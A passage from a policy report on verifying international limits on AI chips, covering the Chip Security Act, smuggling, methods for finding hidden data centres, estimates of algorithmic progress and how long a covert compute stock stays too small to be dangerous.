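### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would make a check of this kind compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the original version would have required exporters of the most powerful AI chips to build in security mechanisms, which might include regular location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

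The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, goes through its main provisions:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The original bill allowed 180 days.
- The department chooses the mechanism. Pings are one option, and periodic inspections at the buyer's premises are another.
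- Within the same year, the department must make a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.
- The department has two years to study stronger mechanisms, and up to two more in which it may, but need not, require them.
- It may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but this too is optional.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger one as late as December 2030. In Plan A's story, the United States and China strike their deal before then.

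In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Act in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this route is stifling debate on a new kind of export control.

The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the text rules out requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, and names kill switches as an example. The provision answers that objection, but it also means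 the Act would not give anyone the power to halt the chips in a rival's data centres, a power central to Plan A.

It has become harder to argue that chip tracking is infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits with the demonstrations on H100s and with CSET's assessment. CSIS also questions whether foreign buyers would still trust American chips that carry such controls, which a working prototype cannot settle.

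Three weeks after Foster's remarks, on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. This was the first time he had acknowledged that chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

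Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026). The senators showed little interest in that explanation. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott, a Republican, asking whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asking why the government allowed the sales to go on. Now that Nvidia agrees that smuggling happens, some form of tracking has support in both parties.

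### When the importing country has agreed to inspection

All this evidence concerns a control that only one side wants. The United States forbids the sales, but Epoch AI points out that reselling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. This is partly why journalists could find and count the dealers. Under the MIRI draft or Plan A, a Chinese company that bought chips on the grey market would break its own country's rules. Commercial smuggling of the present kind should then shrink considerably, and the 660,000 H100-equivalents already in China would have to be declared.

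Under a mutual regime, the cheat might instead be a government, with resources that no smuggler has. American firms own most of the world's AI compute and can openly buy more, so China would have at least as much reason to worry about chips missing from the American declaration as the United States would have about China's. The smuggling figures are a poor guide to either risk, because they measure what traders could do against an overstretched export bureau, not what a government could do against resident inspectors.

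Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring new chips go only to those data centres, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the monitoring of known data centres to hold up well, since inspectors can watch each chip and, in the worst case, have the power cut. Controls on new chips should hold up too, because so few factories can make them. The search for undeclared chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as dangerous training needs less hardware. The eight proposals they review focus less on this search than on monitoring known sites.

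If new chips are properly controlled, though, this search mostly concerns the stock that exists when the agreement begins. It is then a problem of accounting:

$$H = P - R - V,$$

where $P$ is the number of chips ever made, $R$ the number that officials have confirmed as scrapped, $V$ the number that inspectors have seen, and $H$ whatever is left. Since $H$ is a small difference between large numbers, small errors matter. With 200 million chips in the world, an error of 1 per cent in the production records would amount to 2 million chips.

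Researchers using public information have already done part of this accounting. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million more are attributable to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could be traced with more work, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. Governments that could demand sales records from the manufacturers should be able to trace more.

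Pings would help less here than with export controls. An American exporter only needs to know whether a chip is in China, but an inspector there has to tell the declared building from another site in the same province. Each millisecond of delay in the reply adds up to 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. Inspectors would have to establish the exact site by other means, such as cameras, seals and visits.

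### Finding a hidden data centre

No single method finds undeclared chips reliably, so every serious proposal relies on several. They differ a good deal in how ready they are.

| Method | What it can find | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and ownership records | The owner of a chip, though often not the building | In use now; public sources alone reach 78 per cent of chips |
| Power use | Large, steady loads, from about 10 megawatts | Utilities can already measure it, but other industries have similar loads |
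| Satellite images | Big cooling plants, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above | Usable now without the other side's consent; little published testing |
| Inspections | What is actually inside a building | Long practised at nuclear sites; no treaty yet provides for them at AI data centres |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Projects of any size that enough people know about | Long established, but nobody outside the agencies can estimate the success rate |

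The satellite figure comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, whereas smaller ones use much the same equipment as other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one study can show that detection works at this scale but not where it stops working, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more.

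Power records also can't identify an AI project, though a large steady load gives inspectors a reason to look more closely. Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that estimate is probably too low. Many cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw that much too.

Inspections can settle the question if inspectors know where to look. Researchers estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt worldwide. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors could not search at random and would depend on the other methods for leads.

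Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret site in a given year, and that their failures are unrelated. The site then has a 34 per cent chance of surviving the first year ($0.7^3$) and a 12 per cent chance of surviving two, which would be a serious deterrent. But the failures are related, because a smaller site has less visible cooling, a less noticeable power load and fewer employees who might talk. Combining the methods therefore works best at large sites, where each already works fairly well.

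Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were trying to hide them. They cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Their assessment covers only the technology, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and what would happen after a discovery.

The MIRI draft sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find. At that size, the regime would depend almost entirely on honest declarations, sales records and people willing to report violations. MIRI researchers have found a gap in their own threshold and proposed a way to close it. A low threshold still has some use because it makes possessing an undeclared cluster a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what its owner was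 training.

### How large a covert project could be

In *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. *AI 2040* estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries go about their tasks competently.

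They expect the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the stock at the end of 2025. Their range for a secret project therefore runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. An early median of 1.5 million did not account for the chance that someone would detect the project. In the branch where China runs a secret project, they give it about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the world total.

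A covert project of 500,000 chips can fit with the claim, repeated in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, that the regime would track 98.5 per cent of chips. Alexander writes that each side could locate 98.5 per cent of *the other's* chips, so the denominator is China's stock alone. The 500,000 chips would be 1.5 per cent of a Chinese stock of 33 million, about a sixth of the world's 200 million. If the claim referred to all 200 million, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 3 million chips, six times the size of the covert project and slightly above the plan's own range.

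China's present share, counting smuggled chips, is closer to a tenth. If that held until 2029, 1.5 per cent of its stock would be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. On this reading the two figures are of the same order of magnitude. They don't match exactly, but they needn't, because the unlocated chips would not all belong to one secret project, and a project might also acquire chips from outside China.

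It is harder to say whether half a million H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already moved more than that into China, amounting to 3 per cent of the world's compute. The covert project in the story has only a quarter of 1 per cent of the 2029 stock. With 3 per cent, it would have 6 million H100-equivalents, twelve times as many, and would catch up more than two years sooner if algorithms improved threefold each year.

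There are good reasons to expect a smaller share. The present leak built up over at least two years, when the export bureau had few staff and the chips could be sold legally at their destination. Plan A would put both countries' auditors inside the chip companies. The chips already in China belong to many different owners, and by 2029 they will be old. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would also draw about 500 megawatts, fifty times the load at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Plan A considers it very likely that inspectors would find a project of that size, though it is less confident about the early years than about the late 2030s, when it expects better verification technology and working lie detectors.

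However, the estimate assumes that the American government would carry out the plan competently and that China would start only a year ahead. The record of the export controls gives little support to the first assumption. A government that expected a deal might also start much earlier, and chips sold before anyone kept proper records would be the hardest to account for.

The date when record-keeping starts therefore matters. If the world's stock does grow tenfold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029, nine-tenths of the chips that matter to Plan A did not exist when Epoch AI made its count. With steady growth, just over half of the 2029 stock would leave the factory after December 2027, the likely deadline for the Chip Security Act's first requirement. The Act would cover only exports, and its register of locations and users is optional. If the Commerce Department chose to keep that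 register, inspectors in 2029 could check many of the chips outside the United States against it, and would have far fewer to trace from old invoices.

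## Better algorithms and the shrinking need for compute

Even if inspectors stopped every further leak, a hidden stock of chips would become more useful each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. The strength of this premise, the second in the argument against durability, depends mostly on $g$, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates of $g$ range from about 1.3 to well over 10.

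### How long a hidden stock stays too small

Let $R$ be the compute that a dangerous training run needs today, divided by the compute that a covert project has hidden. The catch-up formula from the start of the report then becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

Plan A's covert project would hold about 1/400 of the world's AI chips. If a dangerous training run needed all of the world's chips for as long as the project could spend on training, $R$ would be 400. The project would then catch up after about 5.5 years at $g = 3$, 8.6 years at $g = 2$ and 14.8 years at $g = 1.5$.

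Finding half of the hidden chips would double $R$ but add less than eight months to the wait at $g = 3$, whereas slowing $g$ from 3 to 2 would add more than three years. A ratio of 400 is generous, since no developer puts all the world's chips into one run. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous run would take, but if it needed a tenth of those chips, the wait at $g = 3$ would be 3.4 years.

The formula leaves out several things that would bring the date forward. A patient project can train for a year where a company would train for three months, and so get four times as much compute from the same chips. It can also start from a released or stolen model and do only the further training. Other omitted factors would push the date back. Chips wear out, and a covert project needs data, skilled people and spare compute for experiments. The formula also assumes that the project gets every improvement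 on the day it is made, and that regulation cannot change $g$. The main reply to the second premise is that a cap on chips would change $g$.

### How fast the need is falling

The best-known estimate is that better algorithms make language models three times as efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reached it in 2024 by comparing hundreds of models, and it amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher, and all of them are very uncertain.

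Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where much of the uncertainty comes from. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On that scale, a model's capability $C$ rises with the logarithm of its training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of

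$$g = e^{\Delta b / k}.$$

To find $k$, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family at several sizes with one recipe. An average $k$ of 0.168 and a yearly rise in $b$ of 0.297 give a $g$ of about 6. Because $k$ is in an exponent, small differences in it change $g$ a lot. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold gain. The full range for $g$ is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

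Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate about 3.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) get 2.1 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by adding up the effects of individual inventions. At the high end, a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a rate that one commenter thought was an overestimate. The lowest figure, about 1.3, comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author has never trained a language model and invites correction.

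Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work. Its author's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though the author warns that this guess might change from day to day.

| Source | What the estimate covers | $g$ | Catch-up time if $R = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms only, since 2018 | 1.3 | 23 years |
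| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012 to 2023, in ever larger runs | 2.1 | 8.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training | 3 | 5.5 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 | 4.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages that teach reasoning | 10 | 2.6 years |

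The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2026 essay looks only at the learning algorithm and concludes that the field has found less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and one correction to how developers scale it up. Estimates based on benchmark scores also include the effect of better training data, which may be larger. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares model recipes and open datasets from 2019 with recent ones and attributes most of the gain to the data, though it says it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

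In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and a recent open project called nanochat matches its performance for $73. The essay roughly breaks this 600-fold saving into factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and eight from better data. Excluding the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

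One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation greatly helps anyone trying to match a level that somebody else has reached, but it cannot take a developer past the best existing teacher. The MIRI draft would therefore limit progress from distillation by freezing the frontier, whereas Plan A would keep supplying better teachers to everyone, including a covert project with ordinary access to legal models.

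The remaining disagreement comes from weak data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and AI models soon reach the maximum score on any one benchmark. Some statistical models also wrongly assume that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the evidence supports a gain of "several times per year", because different methods lead to that conclusion. Governments should probably plan for values of $g$ from 3 to 10, because a regime designed around $g = 3$ could last only half as long as its designers expect.

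### Falling prices are a different measurement

A more recent figure is larger. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The full analysis, in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

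Setting $g = 13$ would misuse the figure, which concerns the price customers pay to run a finished model, whereas $g$ concerns the compute needed to train one. It would give a catch-up time of only 2.3 years for $R = 400$. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

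Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year in total. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer and which therefore sell at close to cost. After they also divided out the improvement in hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained. This figure measures efficiency in running models, and its similarity to the threefold figure for training is probably a coincidence. The 2026 essay attributes this efficiency gain mainly to distillation.

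The price trend depends on how price is measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the posted price of the same model fell by about 10 per cent a year over 2025 and 2026, and that the price adjusted for quality fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text while reasoning.

### Would a cap on chips also slow the algorithms?

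The main reply to the second premise is that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Some methods improve results only in large training runs, and researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. If either effect is strong, a cap on chips lowers $g$ as well as the hidden stock, and the simple formula overstates how fragile a regime is.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on large runs. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with an older method, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced, which is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

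The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest accuracy target to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical size for training runs in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the change of design. At that size, the correction to how developers scale up Transformers, which divides compute more evenly between bigger models and more data, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The change of design and the scaling correction, whose benefits both depend on size, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

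For runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the same period might be as little as twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain that the team credits to hardware in a decade. The estimate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. On this account, much of what earlier studies measured as a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones, whose benefit grew as developers of notable models increased their compute about fourfold a year. If compute stopped growing, this part of $g$ would disappear.

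*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as established. It also describes an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. In that version, even if AI systems doing research suddenly made algorithms much better, capability would rise little until someone had accumulated more chips.

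The evidence is weaker than this confidence suggests. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the headline results depend on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two designs' growth rates by a quarter, the changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain. But they did not run experiments on training data, and they left out the later stages of training. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by changes that depend on scale.

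Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, a small group with a few chips would struggle to benefit from them, but the covert project in Plan A's story would have much less difficulty. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year, a million times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 352-fold gain. It would miss only future methods that need even larger runs.

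### If research needs experiments

Whitfill and colleagues studied the other effect, the need for compute in research. They forecast an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person takes, that the system can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

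The time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$. Efficiency improves with the compute used for experiments, $E$. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Since compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

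To check their model, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their model predicts that time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation. The researchers do not call this decisive, since it rests on two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. They then applied their model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those that complete them 80 per cent of the time are delayed by seven years.

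A slowdown is milder than a cap, but the same equation shows what a freeze would do. Suppose the compute available for experiments stops growing on the day a regime begins, when algorithms are improving by a factor of $g$ a year. Solving for the time until efficiency has risen $R$-fold gives

$$t = \frac{R^{\beta}-1}{\beta \ln g}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the original formula. With $R = 400$ and $g = 3$, the catch-up time rises from 5.5 years to 7.5 at $\beta = 0.1$, 15 at $\beta = 0.3$ and 35 at $\beta = 0.5$. These values of $\beta$ are only illustrations, but the resulting times cover the 15 to 30 years that one LessWrong commenter hoped to gain from Plan A*, the variant that restricts chips and leaves algorithms alone. That hope is reasonable if ideas get harder to find fairly quickly. Otherwise, Plan A* would gain far less time.

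The model also assumes that compute is the only input to research that matters. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whether that could happen depends on the returns to research. If doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each improvement speeds up the next. Some of the estimates that Epoch AI reviews are above this threshold and others are below it. The review's author thinks a shortage of compute makes a software-only singularity less likely but does not rule it out. The assumption is least safe for a covert project, the case that matters most here, because a project with half a million chips could use many of them to run AI researchers.

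The effect of a cap on algorithmic research also depends on whether it limits single runs or the total number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Barnett of the inventions behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the cluster size at which the MIRI draft requires registration, and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which it requires permission for a run. Limits on single runs would therefore leave much useful research unrestricted. A limit on the total number of chips would make that research more expensive, because researchers would have to compete with everyone else for machines.

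However, developers at leading companies report that many ideas work well in small runs but fail in large ones. A researcher without a big cluster can still produce new ideas, but cannot easily tell which will work at scale.

### A discovery on a small machine

All of these estimates describe improvements to one family of methods, and a new method might need far less compute from the start. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that people who work on any given approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows, so the slow gains in language models are weak evidence of what a different approach could do. It predicts a later kind of AI that does not depend on training data and needs very little compute to reach human-level generality. Researchers could then test ideas quickly on ordinary machines, and the step to superintelligence might be sudden.

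If that is right, $R$ drops below one on the day of the discovery, and no estimate of $g$ can predict the drop. The essay offers little evidence that such a method exists, and its author admits that the history of language models only weakly supports the idea. Epoch AI's reviewer objects that large gains at a fixed level of compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them.

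Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention that depends on scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a chip shortage would make such inventions harder to discover as well as to use. Their main example only partly supports this. They cite an earlier estimate that the Transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, an amount of computation that 16 H100s could perform in about ten minutes. An advantage that large would be obvious on hardware that neither proposed regime would track.

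A regime has to treat such a discovery as a standing risk. If the chance of one were 2 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of one within ten years would be 18 per cent. Controls on chips would do little to reduce this risk, except by making experiments scarcer.

### A fixed level or the frontier

The catch-up formula gives the time until a project reaches a fixed level of capability. It doesn't show whether the project can keep up with the best models in the world, because leading developers' algorithms improve too. Pilz, Heim and Brown drew this distinction in 2023. Suppose a covert project uses the same methods as its legal rivals, which have 400 times the compute. At $g = 3$, the project reaches today's frontier after 5.5 years, but by then the frontier has moved. The rivals still have 400 times the compute, so better algorithms alone never close the gap.

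The fixed level of capability matters for harms that one model can cause regardless of which models other people have, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It also matters for superintelligence, if the first system that nobody can control would be a catastrophe. The trend here is unfavourable to regulators. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. This finding is about running finished models rather than training them, but it shows how soon a capability spreads after release.

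Relative position matters more for military and economic rivalry. It also matters for some defences, since a government with better models could find and fix weaknesses before an attacker with older models exploited them. Controls that only preserve a lead can therefore be worthwhile against a rival state, even when they are nearly useless against a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

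Plan A would raise its ceiling over time, so legal models would normally stay ahead of a covert project of the expected size. The MIRI draft would halt legal development, so a covert project that kept improving its algorithms would eventually overtake everyone else. A halt therefore depends more than Plan A does on stopping research as well as training.

### Can governments restrict the research itself?

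Scher, who is also the first author of the MIRI draft, examines how governments could verify a ban on some AI research. The paper catalogues 28 mechanisms, which fall into four groups by target:

- For covert projects, governments could reward whistleblowers, gather intelligence, interview researchers, search premises and run sting operations.
- Organisations with the skill to do banned research, such as today's AI companies, would declare themselves. They might host resident auditors, register research plans and let automated tools review their code.
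- Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing, including whether an AI system is using them to work on forbidden problems.
- Governments could limit the spread of algorithms, data and models that are able to do AI research.

Several of these have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because it lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site but no member has ever done so.

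Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence as the most promising ways to find secret projects. For declared companies, the paper favours automated review, with a human seeing a case only when something looks wrong. It also recommends that inspectors check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group that found a better method on a small hidden cluster would want to exploit it on a large monitored one, and this check would stop it from doing so openly. The check would not help if the group also had a large hidden cluster.

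The number of people to watch is manageable, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses, speculatively, that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. At 10 per cent, the 5.5-year wait would become 55 years if the yearly logarithmic gain fell in proportion to effort. The wait would be about 17 years if progress followed the square root of effort, because the best ideas survive when weaker projects close. Either would be a large gain for the regime. But the estimate applies to researchers who fear prosecution, and a state running a secret programme would protect its staff from prosecution.

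Automation could undo much of this. AI systems may soon do most AI research, and they are easier to copy and harder to notice than people. However, Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists. After automation, though, a hidden data centre would no longer need to recruit many experts, so there would be fewer of the whistleblowers the scheme relies on.

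A less intrusive option is to keep new methods secret. Scher notes that outsiders would then have only what the open research community knows, perhaps several months behind the leading companies. American law already treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone conceives it. The benefit is limited, however. If a covert project learns of each method $L$ years late, its catch-up time becomes

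$$t = L + \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

A year of secrecy thus lengthens the wait by only one year, whereas halving the pace of progress doubles it, adding 5.5 years. Algorithmic secrets are also hard to keep, because many are small enough for an employee to carry out in their head, and Scher doubts that companies could keep them from a determined state.

Plan A takes the opposite course and requires research to be published. This would stop any company or country from gaining a large lead through secret methods, but it would also help a covert project. On the formula above, that added help is modest if secrets would leak within months anyway. Publication would also help regulators judge how much compute a dangerous run now needs, and so where to set a limit, though companies could give them that information in confidence. The case for openness is weakest for a rare discovery that makes $R$ collapse,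 because no later rule could take back the published method. A regime could reasonably publish ordinary improvements and withhold exceptional ones, if officials could tell which were exceptional.

Many critics doubt that officials could tell which research to ban. Scher's paper deliberately leaves that question open and concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. If important inventions can look modest in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, even the inventors may not know what they have until they try it at scale, and a reviewer reading a written proposal would know less. Better data would be even harder to restrict, because an agreement would first have to define what counts as an improvement. Mistaken refusals would also do harm, and Scher warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents.

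The MIRI draft's list of approved methods removes the need for some of these judgements, because members must approve a new method before it is used in large training runs, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. That rule is workable where inspectors already control the machines. But it would block many harmless improvements, and it would not cover the small experiments in which, by Barnett's figures, about half of the important inventions began.

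## Better chips, ordinary computers and a second supply chain

The third premise of the argument against durability is that a covert project's hardware would improve along with its algorithms, because chips outside the controls keep getting better and cheaper.

The price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. A fixed budget therefore buys about 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much compute each year. If $h$ is now the factor by which the hidden compute grows each year, while the need still shrinks by a factor of $g$, the catch-up time becomes

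$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln h}.$$

With the earlier values of $R = 400$ and $g = 3$, better hardware cuts the wait from about 5.5 years to 4.1. The effect is larger when algorithms improve slowly:

| $g$ | Catch-up time with no new chips ($h = 1$) | Catch-up time with $h = 1.43$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 | 8.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |

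Uncontrolled hardware would thus do the most harm to a regime that managed to slow research. An older estimate, CNAS (2024), projected that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, which roughly matches the two rates combined (3 × 1.43 ≈ 4.3).

However, $h$ exceeds one only if the project can keep getting new chips. If every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, progress at Nvidia or TSMC does not improve a stock hidden years earlier, and that stock shrinks as chips fail. If a tenth of it failed each year, $h$ would be 0.9 and the wait would lengthen to six years.

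So the third premise holds only if there is a source of chips that the regime doesn't cover. Apart from smuggling, the two main candidates are the computers that ordinary people buy and factories in a country that has not joined.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Plan A estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers could train a frontier model, which would mean linking hundreds of millions of devices. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and most of these devices have little memory and slow connections, so each would contribute much less than its arithmetic speed suggests. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips in several places, not phones. He can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting so many of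 the world's computers, and doesn't believe it could do so in secret.

Scattered devices are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues that the idle AI accelerators in American laptops and other local devices could raise the country's usable AI capacity by 30 to 40 per cent if they shared work with data centres. This extra capacity wouldn't train a new model from scratch. But in the later stages of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and much of that work is running the model. Consumer devices could therefore become more useful for training than the 0.1 per cent figure suggests.

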